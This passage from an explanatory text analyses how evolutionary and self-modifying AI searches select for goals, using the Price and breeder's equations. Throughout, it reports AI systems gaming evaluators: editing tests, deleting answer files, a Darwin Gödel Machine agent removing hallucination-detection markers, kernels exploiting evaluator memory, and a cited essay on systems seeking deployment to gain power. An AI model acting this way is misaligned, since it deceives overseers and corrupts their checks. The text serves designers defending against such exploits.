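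The selection term, Cov(w, z)/w̄, is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more offspring. The transmission term, E(w Δz)/w̄, is the average difference in the trait between parents and offspring, weighted by each parent's number of offspring. It covers everything other than selection, including random mutation, rewriting by a language model, and changes in the environment.

The covariance also equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of a straight line fitted to offspring number against the trait. Gardner (2020) points out in *Price's equation made clear* that this restates Darwin's argument, since selection needs both variation and a link between the trait and reproduction.

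### Honest and exploiting agents

Suppose a grader's score determines how many offspring each of 100 coding agents leaves. Ninety do the task honestly and leave an average of 1.0 offspring each. Ten exploit the grader, perhaps by editing its tests, and leave an average of 1.5 each. The next generation has 90 + 15 = 105 agents, of which 15, or 14.3%, are exploiters. If offspring always behave like their parents, the ratio of exploiters to honest agents grows by half every generation. It starts at 1 to 9, so exploiters become the majority after six rounds of reproduction.

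The Price equation shows this if z is 1 for exploiters and 0 for honest agents. The average number of offspring is 1.05, so the covariance is 0.1 × 1.5 − 1.05 × 0.1 = 0.045. Dividing by 1.05 gives a selection term of 4.3 percentage points, and the transmission term is zero.

If a language model rewrites every offspring and removes the exploit from half of the exploiters' offspring, only 7.5 of the 105 new agents are exploiters, so their share falls to 7.1%. Selection still favours exploiting as much as before, but exploiters' offspring now differ from their parents by −0.5 on average. This makes the transmission term 0.1 × 1.5 × (−0.5)/1.05, or −7.1 points.

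| | Offspring copy their parents | Half of exploiters' offspring become honest |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters before | 10% | 10% |
| Selection term | +4.29 points | +4.29 points |
| Transmission term | 0 | −7.14 points |
| Exploiters after | 14.3% | 7.1% |
| Average offspring per agent, before and after | 1.050, 1.071 | 1.050, 1.036 |

When exploiters are rare, the average agent leaves about one offspring, so exploiters decline if each leaves fewer than one exploiting offspring. With a conversion rate c, that means 1.5(1 − c) < 1, so the break-even rate is one third. A test that stopped exploiters from reproducing would also have to catch a third of them. When exploiters are a share p of the population, the break-even rate is (1 − p)/3, which is 30% at the starting share of 10%. A rate below one third limits exploiters without removing them; at 20%, for example, they settle at 40% of the population.

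Honest agents can also have offspring that exploit the grader. If half of the exploiters' offspring become honest but 1% of honest agents' offspring pick up the exploit, exploiters settle at about 3.6% instead of disappearing. A designer who can't repair a grader may therefore be able to keep exploitation low through the variation operator, but the operator has to keep converting exploiters' offspring in every generation.

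Critics call the Price equation a tautology. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to Johan Cruyff's advice to score one more goal than the opponent. Gardner replies that the equation was meant to define the parts of evolutionary change, not to predict it. The critics are right that it can't forecast a search by itself. The sixth-generation result above also required assuming that offspring numbers and inheritance stay the same, and Frank agrees that the equation alone doesn't contain enough information to follow a population over many generations.

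The equation is more useful for diagnosing a search that is already running. *Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization* (2013) proposes using the two terms to measure separately how much selection and the variation operators contribute to progress, and a designer could do the same for a goal. If exploitation is rising through the selection term, the grader needs repair. If it is rising through the transmission term, the variation operator is introducing exploits into the offspring of honest agents, and a better grader would have to keep selecting against new ones. The equation can also be applied at nested levels, so the same records can be used to separate selection among groups from selection within them.

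### Fisher's theorem

The trait z can be the number of offspring itself. Suppose there is no mutation and the surroundings stay the same, so that offspring reproduce exactly as well as their parents did. The transmission term is then zero, and because the covariance of w with itself is its variance, the Price equation becomes

Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄ ≥ 0.

This is a version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. It means that average fitness rises as long as the agents differ in fitness. In the example, the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5² = 0.0225, and dividing by 1.05 gives the increase from 1.050 to 1.071. All of that increase comes from exploitation, so the theorem is no reason to expect that selection will favor good goals.

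With mutation, average fitness can fall. It fell from 1.050 to 1.036 when half of the exploiters' offspring became honest, a change the designer would welcome. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives the theorem for biological evolution without mutation, but shows that fitness need not rise among AI programs that design their successors, where one generation can differ greatly from the last. If each program designs a single successor that is slightly worse than itself, fitness can decline to zero, since there are no alternatives to select.

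### Traits that come in degrees

An agent might check its work in 30% of situations or in 80%. Animal breeders predict how selection changes such traits with the breeder's equation,

R = h²S.

The selection differential S is the chosen parents' average minus the population's average, and the response R is their offspring's average minus that same population average. The heritability h² is roughly the fraction of the parents' advantage that their offspring inherit.

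If the trait follows a bell curve and the designer keeps the top 20%, the parents average about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. Breeders call this number the selection intensity, i. With a heritability of 0.5, the offspring average 0.7 standard deviations above the old mean. In the Price equation, the selection term is +1.4 and the transmission term is −0.7, because the offspring lose half of their parents' advantage.

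Selection in an evolving population also changes traits that have no effect on fitness if they covary with traits that raise it. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) gives the effect of selection on several traits at once as Δz̄ = Mf, where the vector f lists how steeply fitness rises with each trait and the matrix M holds the traits' variances and covariances. Gradient descent has the same form, with the gradient as f and an M that scales every direction equally.

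The lecture notes *Selection on Multiple Traits* calculate how far it moves from breeding values, which are the parts of traits that parents pass on. Say we select on trait x and watch trait y. Selection raises the average breeding value of x by i·h_x of its standard deviations. Let r be the genetic correlation, meaning the correlation between the two traits' breeding values. The breeding value of y then rises by r·i·h_x of its own standard deviations, each of which is worth h_y standard deviations of the trait itself. So the correlated response, in standard deviations of y, is

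CR = i h_x h_y r.

Suppose we select agents for speed, which has a genetic correlation of 0.4 with skipping safety checks, and both traits have a heritability of 0.5. If only the top 20% become parents, skipping rises by 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.28 standard deviations per generation. If that continued for five generations, the average agent would skip more checks than about 92% of the original population did.

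The increase in skipping per unit of speed gained is the same at any selection intensity, so milder selection doesn't reduce it. Keeping only the top 5% raises the intensity to 2.06 and the correlated response in skipping to 0.41, but speed improves in the same proportion. To get speed with less skipping, the designer has to lower the genetic correlation or select on both traits.

Breeders also use correlated responses on purpose. Selecting on x produces r·h_x/h_y times as much change in y as selecting on y directly, a ratio that *Genetic Evaluation Weight, Carcass and Stayability in Nellore Females* calculates for cattle. Suppose a noisy test of honesty has a heritability of 0.1, while a simpler measure has a heritability of 0.8 and a genetic correlation of 0.6 with honesty. Selecting on the simpler measure would improve honesty 1.7 times as fast as selecting on the test, for as long as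 the correlation lasted.

### How long the estimates last

Walsh (2016), in *Univariate and Multivariate Selection*, says that the initial genetic variances usually predict a few generations of response satisfactorily but have essentially no predictive power over the long term. Selection makes some variants common and others rare, which changes the variances and correlations the prediction depends on. Even in the simple example of the exploiters, whose share rises by 4.3 points in the first generation, a straight-line projection has them passing half in the tenth generation instead of the sixth. The rise speeds up as the population becomes more mixed, then slows as honest agents run out.

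In *Heritability in Morphological Robot Evolution*, De Carlo, Ferrante and colleagues (2021) selected simulated modular robots for speed, in populations of 100 over 50 generations. They estimated heritability as the slope of a line fitted to offspring's trait values against the average of their two parents' values. The initial heritability of speed was 0.74 when a tree listed each robot's parts directly, and 0.35 when the search instead evolved rules for growing the robot. Robots with the tree encoding improved faster over the first ten generations, as the breeder's equation predicts, even though the other population began with more fast individuals. Their number of limbs, which the researchers didn't select for, also changed faster at first.

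The estimates then went out of date. For robots grown from rules, heritability rose at first and later became highly unstable. Diversity in most traits had collapsed by about generation 20, and a line fitted through a cluster of nearly identical robots can have almost any slope.

Frequent measurement helps in estimating the effects of selection. *Eleven generations of selection for the duration of fertility* describes a duck-breeding programme in which researchers estimated genetic merit from birds measured in every generation. After eleven generations, the selected trait had risen by 4.36, compared with a prediction of 4.00. The side effect on one correlated trait was about 45% larger than predicted, a rise of 1.57 rather than 1.08.

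### Drift in small populations

The calculations so far give averages, but in a small population chance also changes which traits survive, an effect biologists call drift. If the search fills each generation with 100 random draws, the exploiters' share after one generation has an expected value of 14.3% and a standard deviation of 3.5 points, with about a one-in-seven chance that it doesn't rise at all. In a standard model where offspring numbers follow a Poisson distribution, a lone exploiter's line dies out by chance about 42% of the time despite its 50% advantage. One clean run is therefore weak evidence that a grader is safe, so the search is worth repeating several times.

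As a rule of thumb, drift outweighs any advantage or disadvantage smaller than one divided by the population size. Suppose a bad habit reduces an agent's number of offspring by 1%. By a standard approximation, a single new copy of the habit has a 2.5% chance of taking over a population of 30, compared with 3.3% for a habit that has no effect on offspring. In a population of 1,000, the chance is less than one in a billion. A small penalty for deception may therefore have almost no effect in a small search. Drift can be just as strong in a large search if only a few agents ever become parents.

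Population size also affects which solutions a search can keep. In *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations*, LaBar and Adami evolved 100 populations of 100 programs and 100 populations of 10,000 in Avida for 100,000 generations. The large populations reached a higher median fitness (2.05 against 1.85), but 31% of possible mutations to their winning programs were slightly harmful, compared with 11% for the winners from small populations. When the winners then spent 1,000 generations in populations of 50, those from large populations lost 6% of their fitness and those from small populations lost 1%. LaBar and Adami conclude that small populations can't keep improvements made of many small steps, because chance undoes the steps one at a time.

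A safeguard made of many small habits that each raise the score by a fraction of a percent would probably erode in the same way. A designer moving agents from a large search into a small one should check whether such habits survive.

### Survival of the flattest

When mutation is frequent, the fittest variant can lose to a less fit one whose offspring inherit its traits more reliably. In the earlier example, exploiters left 1.5 offspring each, but when half of those lost the exploit, only 0.75 exploiters replaced each one, while each honest agent left one honest offspring. If we picture fitness as height on a landscape, the exploit sits on a tall, narrow peak that offspring easily fall off, and honesty sits on a lower, broader one. Biologists call it "survival of the flattest" when the variant on the broader peak wins.

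*Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) tested this with self-copying programs. From each of 40 ancestors, the researchers evolved one population at a low mutation rate and another at four times that rate. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the program from the low-rate population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When the researchers had these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates, the slower program won in every pair once the rate was high enough.

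Harris gives a formula for a bell-shaped peak in a space of d heritable traits. A population living on the peak grows by a factor of

λ = f_max [2/(2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2)

per generation. Here f_max is the height of the peak, and ν is the squared size of a typical mutation divided by the squared width of the peak. Take two traits, a narrow peak of height 1.5 with ν = 1, and a broad peak of height 1 with ν = 0.1. The narrow peak gives λ = 0.57 and the broad one 0.73, so the broad one wins. If mutations are a tenth as large, the values are 1.36 and 0.97, and the narrow peak wins.

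The effect isn't universal. In the simulations in *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, populations on steep peaks beat populations on flat ones in all but one pairing. In that pairing, the mutation rate was close to the level at which the population on the steep peak could no longer maintain itself.

A designer could use larger or more frequent mutations to remove fragile exploits, much as averaging over perturbed models may do in evolution strategies. But the intended goal could instead be the more fragile one, since a careful policy with many exceptions may break under edits that leave a crude drive for a high score intact. Whether a peak is broad also depends on the variation operator. An exploit that random bit flips would destroy may survive when a language model rewrites the code and preserves what it does.

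### What to measure, and why goals are harder than body size

To estimate what selection will do to a goal in a real search, a designer has to record how many descendants each agent leaves, because archives and diversity rules can keep that number from following the score. The designer also has to measure the goal, and any other traits that might change with it, in parents and offspring under the same conditions. Correlations between traits across agents are not enough, because two traits can be correlated for reasons that offspring don't inherit.

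Small samples make these estimates rough. In the example, the exploiters leave 15 offspring. If five of those offspring are honest, the best estimate of the conversion rate is one third, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 62%. At 12% conversion, exploiters would settle at nearly two thirds of the population, and at 62% they would die out. Estimating the rate to within five percentage points would take about 340 offspring.

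A robot's goal is harder to measure than its length. The designer has to test the robot in many situations, and the result is noisier and depends on which situations the designer tries. De Carlo and colleagues note that even in animals, heritability estimates for behaviour typically range up to about 0.30, while those for body traits average 0.46. Goals may also not vary by degree. A small edit usually changes a robot's length slightly, but a one-word change to an agent's instructions might replace its goal. For such traits, conversion rates like those in the exploiter example describe inheritance better than the breeder's equation does.

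A more serious difficulty is that selection may not distinguish between goals, as with the two robots on the pale floor. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes what AI systems want, describes three kinds of system that could all earn the maximum reward. One seeks reward for its own sake, another earns reward so that it will be deployed and can gain power later, and the third has a set of narrower drives that happen to fit the training tasks. If all three leave the same number of offspring, the starting population, the variation operator and chance determine which one the designer gets. The intended goal may do worse than any of them, because an agent that follows its instructions passes up rewards that a flawed grader gives for disobeying.

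Goals can also change without any reproduction. A follow-up essay, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, says that the model leaves out the effect of an AI system reflecting on its own motivations, which could be the largest influence on them. It also predicts that motivations will spread through something like culture once systems have better memory and communicate more. An agent could then pick up a goal from an agent that isn't its ancestor. The Price equation would include that change in its transmission term, but records of parents and offspring alone wouldn't show where the goal came from.

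## Writing the score that decides which agents reproduce

An automatic score comes from an evaluator, a program that runs a candidate on some tasks, measures what happens and turns the measurements into a number. To score the robot vacuum cleaners, a designer must choose the rooms, decide when each run ends, simulate a scale under the dust bag, and decide how many grams of dirt to subtract for a broken vase. Each decision leaves something out. A search that runs thousands of candidates will probably produce some that score well only because of an omission, and those candidates then become parents.

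*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the people who built them, and divides the failures by what the designer has to repair. Sometimes the scoring formula is wrong. An agent in a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets, so it circled a lagoon and hit the same three over and over instead of finishing the race. In other cases the formula is reasonable, but the simulator or the testing code has a bug. A designer can often repair the same exploit by changing either the formula or the code.

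### Cases from digital evolution

Researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures knew about this problem long before language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) presents 32 of their anecdotes. In one from 1994, Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks and scored their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve legs or move like snakes, but they became tall and rigid and fell over, which moves a tall body quickly. Sims fixed the score by letting each creature settle before measuring its motion.

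Peter Krcah, who bred similar creatures to jump, had to fix his scoring rule more than once. He first scored the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached, and some creatures became towers that stood still. He then scored how far the block that started lowest got from the ground. This produced creatures with a heavy "head" on a long pole. They kicked off, fell head first and swung their feet into the air. Some scored nearly ten times as high as before, which looked like a breakthrough until he watched them.

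GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving them, scored each candidate by the tests it passed. For a sorting program, the tests checked that the output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. In another experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test code then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all its peers, leaving no differences in score to select on. The researchers had to rewrite the scores or forbid certain behaviours before GenProg produced real repairs.

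The anecdote most relevant to goals comes from Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, who evolved neural networks to learn which foods were poisonous. They randomly changed which foods were poisonous every generation, so the networks had to learn this during their lifetimes rather than inherit it. But they always alternated food and poison, and the winning networks ignored nearly all of their sensory input and alternated between eating and not eating. Their choices were correct, and the researchers discovered the trick only by analysing the networks. Presenting the items in random order solved the problem.

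### How the Darwin Gödel Machine selects agents

The candidates in these cases changed blindly. Coding agents can read their own test results and rewrite their own programs, which gives them many more ways to affect a score. The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical system that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped that requirement because such proofs are impossible in practice. For example, an extra tool may help one language model and confuse another. Their system tests each change instead. Its archive starts with a single agent that has only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round an agent from the archive edits its own code to produce a child, and three rules decide what happens to parents and children:

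1. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is roughly proportional to its score and inversely proportional to the number of its children that can still edit code.
2. Each new child attempts ten coding tasks, and enters the archive if it can still edit code.
3. On SWE-bench, a set of problems from real Python projects, the children that pass this stage attempt 50 more tasks. Those that solve over 40% and rank in the archive's top two attempt another 140.

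Lowering the weight of agents that already have children spreads reproduction across more agents. A simplified version of the rule divides each agent's score by one plus its number of children. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four children gets a weight of 10, while one that solves 20% and has no children gets 20, so the weaker agent is twice as likely to reproduce. The discount also slows the spread of an agent that scores high by cheating. But it applies to each agent separately, so the cheating agent's children start without a discount and its lineage can still spread.

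After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent on SWE-bench solved 50.0% of the tasks, up from 20.0% for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. In 2025 the SWE-bench result was comparable to the best open-source agent's score among those the benchmark's team had reproduced. Among other changes, the search had added more precise editing tools and a step that made several attempts and chose the best. Gains were smaller when the researchers removed the archive or had the original agent write every modification.

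### The hallucination experiment

Zhang and colleagues also tried the system on a problem closer to honesty. When its input grew very long, the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model inside the agents sometimes wrote an imaginary tool call and result as ordinary text instead of using its tools. In one log it reported that six tests had passed when it had not run any.

To detect this, the researchers had each agent's code write special markers into the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. On each task, an agent could earn up to one point for avoiding hallucinations and, if it had none, up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. Its score was the average over three SWE-bench tasks, with a maximum of 2. The researchers told the agents not to change the markers and, during self-modification, hid the functions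 that detected the markers.

The search ran for 150 iterations and produced two promising agents. One, node 96, scored 1.67, equivalent to full marks on two tasks and one point on the third. Its ancestors had improved the record of tool use and then tried several remedies, such as deleting an imaginary result from the model's text if the agent had not called a tool. This removes the false results but does not stop the model from inventing them, so it is only a partial solution.

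The other agent, node 114, scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, so the checker had nothing to find, but the model could still hallucinate. A search that kept only its highest-scoring agent would have kept node 114 and discarded node 96. A comment in the edited code describes the change as a switch to a "structured format", so it may have begun as tidying, but selection would reward it whatever its origin.

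Zhang and colleagues report, without giving rates, that this kind of hacking was more frequent when the agents could see the checking functions, so hiding them seems to help. But the checker relied on a log that the agent's own code produced. Hiding the checker would not protect that log, which needed to be outside the agent's reach. Zhang and colleagues suggest something similar, a part of the system that agents cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

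### Hidden checks and held-out tasks

A hidden check gives the agents less information about why they fail, so they will also be slower to fix real faults. The check becomes less reliable with use, because each round of selection passes on a little information about what it rewards, and a lineage can come to fit it without any agent having read its code. So a designer also needs held-out tasks, whose results do not affect which candidates reproduce.

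Automated design of GPU kernels, the small programs that run calculations on graphics processors, shows how large the difference can be. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary system built on language models, could make kernels 10 to 100 times faster. Outside analysts could not verify the gains. The company then said the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a similar exploit, in which a kernel does nothing and the evaluator reads an answer already in memory.

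In a later report from the company, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran an evolutionary system on 200 tasks from the KernelBench test suite. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the tasks with loopholes. To fix this, they built a new test suite that varies the inputs and starting values and measures running time in several ways. They also added language-model reviewers to screen out incorrect kernels before testing on hardware, but these were right only 73% to 82% of the time.

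Even kernels that passed the correctness tests did not always keep their speed advantage on input sizes the search had not used. The advantage shrank for two simple operations but persisted for a more complex one. *SpecBench* measures this sort of difference as a "hacking gap", the relative improvement on the public score minus that on the private score. If a search raises the public score by 60% and the private score by 10%, the gap is 50 percentage points.

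The Darwin Gödel Machine did fairly well on a similar test. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, almost as much as the agent that evolved on Polyglot itself. The agent that evolved on Polyglot solved 24.5% of SWE-bench, only 4.5 points more than the original agent. Zhang and colleagues take these gains as evidence of general skill, which seems right for the first agent. But both benchmarks check whether code works, so a bad habit that neither benchmark detects could carry over along with the skill.

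Held-out tasks require extra evaluations and leave fewer tasks for the search to learn from. They also reveal faults without selecting against them. If a designer repeats the search until a winner passes the held-out tasks, those tasks become part of the selection criterion, and the designer needs new ones.

### Separate scores

Adding several measurements together can hide where a candidate's points come from. In 2002 Bird and Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. Their score combined points for any measurable signal, for a frequency of 25 kHz and for a steady rhythm. One circuit with a near-perfect score turned out to be a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers. With three separate scores, the researchers could have seen how much of its success came from amplification. They would still have had to measure for longer than the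 two-millisecond sampling period, because some radio signals were steady enough over that time to score well.

Separate scores don't produce a single ranking. A common solution is to keep every candidate that no other candidate beats on all the scores at once, but selection becomes much weaker with each added score. If 1,000 candidates have unrelated scores, about seven survive when there are two scores, and about 157 when there are five. An agent that is excellent at the task and terrible at honesty may also survive because no other agent beats it at the task, so someone still has to decide which combinations of scores are acceptable.

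### Penalties and constraints

A large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh a penalty, so a designer who relies on a penalty has to guess the largest gain any exploit could bring.

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, give an example of how wrong such a guess could be. Their system, Vesper, uses coding agents to evolve programs that place 26 non-overlapping circles in a square with sides of length 1, maximizing the sum of the radii. The best human result is 2.634. When they ran the search with a strong model and no check for cheating, the highest score was over 10 billion, so an ordinary penalty would have made no difference.

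The researchers responded by constraining which programs could become parents. A separate reviewer agent reads each program that passes the evaluator, and the system bars any that the reviewer judges to exploit the scoring instead of solving the problem. With the stronger model, the reviewer flagged about 8% of programs in one setup and 17% in another, but it flagged none from a weaker model. Reviewing also used part of the budget, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs.

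Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that the review improved the stronger model's search, but their figures do not clearly support this. The best valid score in one setup was 2.63599 with or without review. In the other, it was 2.63110 with review and 2.63599 without. They ran each setup only twice, and for the searches without review they simply discarded scores above 3 afterwards.

For this problem a designer can calculate a safe limit in advance. The circles have a total area of at most 1, so π Σr² ≤ 1. For any 26 numbers, (Σr)² ≤ 26 Σr². Together these give

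Σr ≤ √(26/π) ≈ 2.88.

The evaluator can reject any score above the limit without losing a genuine solution. It should also check directly that the circles fit in the square and don't overlap, since a cheating solution could score below the limit.

Constraints are harder to write when the forbidden behaviour has no exact definition. *Kevin* (2025) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write GPU kernels. The model sometimes rewrote only the simple operations and left the compute-heavy ones to PyTorch, the standard software its kernels were supposed to replace. The researchers then gave zero reward to any answer containing PyTorch's functional operators. This rule is easy to enforce, but it also rejects an answer that improves the compute-heavy operation and leaves a trivial one to PyTorch.

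A designer can sometimes remove the forbidden option. Dharna and colleagues describe a reinforcement-learning controller for a fusion reactor that kept the plasma stable by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose. This put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine, so the researchers took those coils away from the controller and retrained it.

Vesper's stronger model produced more exploits than its weaker one, whereas *Kevin* reports frequent cheating in smaller models and a switch to a stronger one to reduce it. These findings are compatible. The smaller models in *Kevin* often failed to write any correct kernel, so cheating was probably their only way to earn a reward. On Vesper's circle problem, both models could make honest progress, and the stronger one was better at finding flaws in the evaluator. A designer should therefore choose tasks on which honest candidates can earn some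 reward, and retest the evaluator whenever the search gets a more capable model.

An exploit in the computer game NetHack shows why retesting matters. An agent had to find a character called the Oracle deep in a dungeon. Instead, it stayed on the first level and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. Nearby monsters then sometimes looked like the Oracle, and the evaluator recorded a success. According to Dharna and colleagues, previously tried algorithms had not found this trick.

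### Proofs, minimal bars and caps

Formal verification proves that a program meets a written specification on every possible input, so the program can't pass just by fitting the test inputs. It does not help if the specification is incomplete. GenProg's sorting program returned an empty list, which counts as sorted, so a proof checker would accept it unless the specification also required the output to contain the same items as the input. Writing complete specifications takes expert work, and nobody knows how to write one for whether an agent is pursuing the intended goal.

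An exact check also needs protection from tampering. Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, told Dharna and colleagues that the system found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to one that was easier to match. Running the checker separately, where candidates cannot write to its memory, would prevent this.

A minimal bar reduces the reward for exploiting a score. If every agent above the bar has the same chance of reproducing, cheating to raise a score that already passes brings no extra descendants, although cheating to clear the bar still does. A minimal bar also slows progress. Under the breeder's equation, a bar that 80% of agents clear gives a selection intensity of 0.35, compared with 1.4 for keeping the top 20%, so a trait improves only a quarter as fast per generation. The Darwin Gödel Machine has a minimal bar only for entering the archive. Higher scores still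 improve an agent's chance of becoming a parent, so exploits like node 114's still help an agent reproduce.

Designers can also cap the score. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), some evolved cloud-scheduling programs searched the running software for the evaluator's functions and tried to use them to test possible answers and submit the best. Genuine solutions reached about 0.01 and the cheats typically exceeded 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015. Unlike the limit for circles, this cap is based on past results and could discard a real breakthrough. The researchers applied it after the search, so it filtered the results but did not affect which programs reproduced.

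### Objective scores and human judgement

Objective criteria may be safer than human judgement, because a candidate can't improve a measured time by impressing a judge. An experiment that Dharna and colleagues recount provides some evidence for this. People watched video clips of a simulated robot hand and judged which showed the hand coming closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The experimenters addressed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

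Language-model judges have similar weaknesses. ACES, a system that evolves programming puzzles, used one model to write the puzzles and another to label the skills they required. The writing model began adding comments that described simple puzzles as requiring advanced skills, and the labelling model labelled them accordingly. The researchers fixed this by showing the labelling model only the code.

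But GenProg's tests, the kernel timings and the sum of the radii were all objective, and searches exploited every one of them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that exploits are frequent in AlphaEvolve experiments, even though a reviewing agent catches many common ones before the search starts. One user's search created a new kind of list and redefined its length.

The main advantage of an objective score is that its failures are easier to repair. A score of 10 billion on the circle problem is obviously impossible, and anyone can rerun the program and fix the evaluator. When a judge's approval decides which agents reproduce, selection favours whatever looks good to that judge, including faults the judge can't see. But an objective score measures only what someone has managed to define. In the hallucination experiment, this was the presence of markers, a poor substitute for honesty.

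People discovered many of these exploits by looking at the winners. Krcah watched his creatures jump, and the cloud-scheduling researchers read the programs. Human judgement therefore seems most useful as an audit outside the selection loop. If 5% of the high-scoring agents cheat, inspecting 60 of them at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one cheat, provided the inspectors can recognise cheating. The designer should then repair the evaluator and rerun the search, because deleting only the agents that inspectors catch would select for cheats they miss.

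## Deciding which kinds of novelty the search rewards

When agents reproduce based on score alone, the population tends to fill with variants of the highest-scoring agent. Open-ended search also needs to reward agents for being different, and the designer has to define what counts as different. That definition influences which goals survive, even if no part of the search explicitly involves goals.

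### Novelty search

To run novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley (2011) set out in *Abandoning Objectives*, the designer picks some measurements of behaviour, such as where a robot ends its run, and treats them as coordinates. A candidate's novelty is its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours among the current and archived candidates:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μ_i),

where μ_1 to μ_k are those neighbours. Suppose k = 2 and three earlier vacuum cleaners finished 1, 3 and 10 metres along a corridor. A new robot that finishes at 2 metres has a novelty of (1 + 1)/2 = 1. One that finishes at 7 metres has a novelty of (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5, so it is more likely to reproduce, whether or not it picked up any dirt.

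Lehman and Stanley ignore the objective because, as in Avida, the route to it may pass through steps that score badly. To get out of a Chinese finger trap, for example, you first have to push your fingers further in. In their experiments, novelty search solved a deceptive maze in fewer evaluations than a search that rewarded progress towards the goal. It also evolved two-legged robots that walked further than those from an objective-based search.

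The formula rewards harmful novelty as much as useful novelty, so a robot vacuum cleaner would score well for falling downstairs if none had done so before. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang, 2025) describes a simulated cheetah that learned to roll in every direction when rewarded for diverse skills, although people would prefer it to run without flipping. The formula also ignores differences that aren't measured. If only the stopping point is recorded, two robots that stop at the same place in the corridor count as behaving identically, even if one broke a vase on the way.

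Later methods usually combine novelty with quality. *MGPO* (2026), a paper on protein design, describes such a method, which uses the formula with k = 3. A new protein replaces its nearest neighbour if it scores higher, or if it is clearly more novel and still close to the best score.

### MAP-Elites on a small grid

MAP-Elites also combines the two. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe it as follows:

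1. Choose a performance score and a few descriptors, and divide the range of each descriptor into bins. The combinations of bins form a grid of cells.
2. Generate some random candidates, run them, and place each in the cell that matches its descriptors. If several belong in one cell, keep the best.
3. Pick a filled cell at random and make a changed copy of its occupant.
4. Run the copy and measure its score and descriptors.
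5. If the matching cell is empty or its occupant scores lower, put the copy there. Otherwise discard the copy. Return to step 3.

Suppose we score robot vacuum cleaners by the dirt they collect in a two-storey house. The descriptors are whether a robot cleans only upstairs or both floors, and whether its worst impact is soft or hard. The first robot stays upstairs, has only soft impacts and collects 30 grams. A copy that rams the furniture collects 34 grams and takes the cell for hard impacts, so the first robot keeps its place. Another copy collects 32 grams with soft impacts and displaces the first robot. We discard a fourth robot that collects 33 grams with hard impacts, although it outscores the 32-gram robot in the next cell. Then a copy rolls off the top stair, lands hard and cleans a small patch downstairs, collecting 5 grams in total.

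| | Soft impacts | Hard impacts |
|---|---|---|
| Upstairs only | 32 g | 34 g |
| Both floors | empty | 5 g |

The robot that fell is the worst so far, but it stays because its cell was empty. Like the other two, it has a one-in-three chance of becoming the next parent.

### What descriptors protect

In this version of MAP-Elites, a high score helps an agent hold its cell but doesn't give it more turns as a parent. The share of parents with a given trait therefore equals the share of filled cells held by agents with that trait, and the descriptors largely determine this share.

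Coding agents that exploit their grader score higher than honest ones, so if the descriptors are program length and running time, exploiters can displace honest agents in one cell after another. If the designer adds a descriptor for whether an agent edits its tests, exploiters never compete with honest agents for cells and can fill at most half of the grid. But the exploiters' cells are now protected too, and once the grid is full they supply half of the parents. The designer could reduce that share by dividing the honest half more finely. With 90 cells for honest agents and 10 for exploiters, exploiters supply a tenth of the parents whatever their scores.

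This works only if the descriptor detects the behaviour. On pale floors, the dirt-tracking and speck-tracking robots would share a cell, and whichever arrived first would keep it, because a tie leaves the occupant in place. A descriptor measured on a patterned carpet would give each robot its own cell, so the designer could see that the search had produced both.

Some recent methods learn descriptors from data instead. In *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025), learned descriptors outperformed a hand-made grid on a simulated robot arm with some joints restricted. The grid would have needed prior knowledge of the restrictions to be competitive. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) uses a vision model to derive descriptors from videos of behaviour. Learning descriptors saves work but gives the designer less control, because the designer no longer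 decides which differences get their own cell.

### Asking people which differences matter

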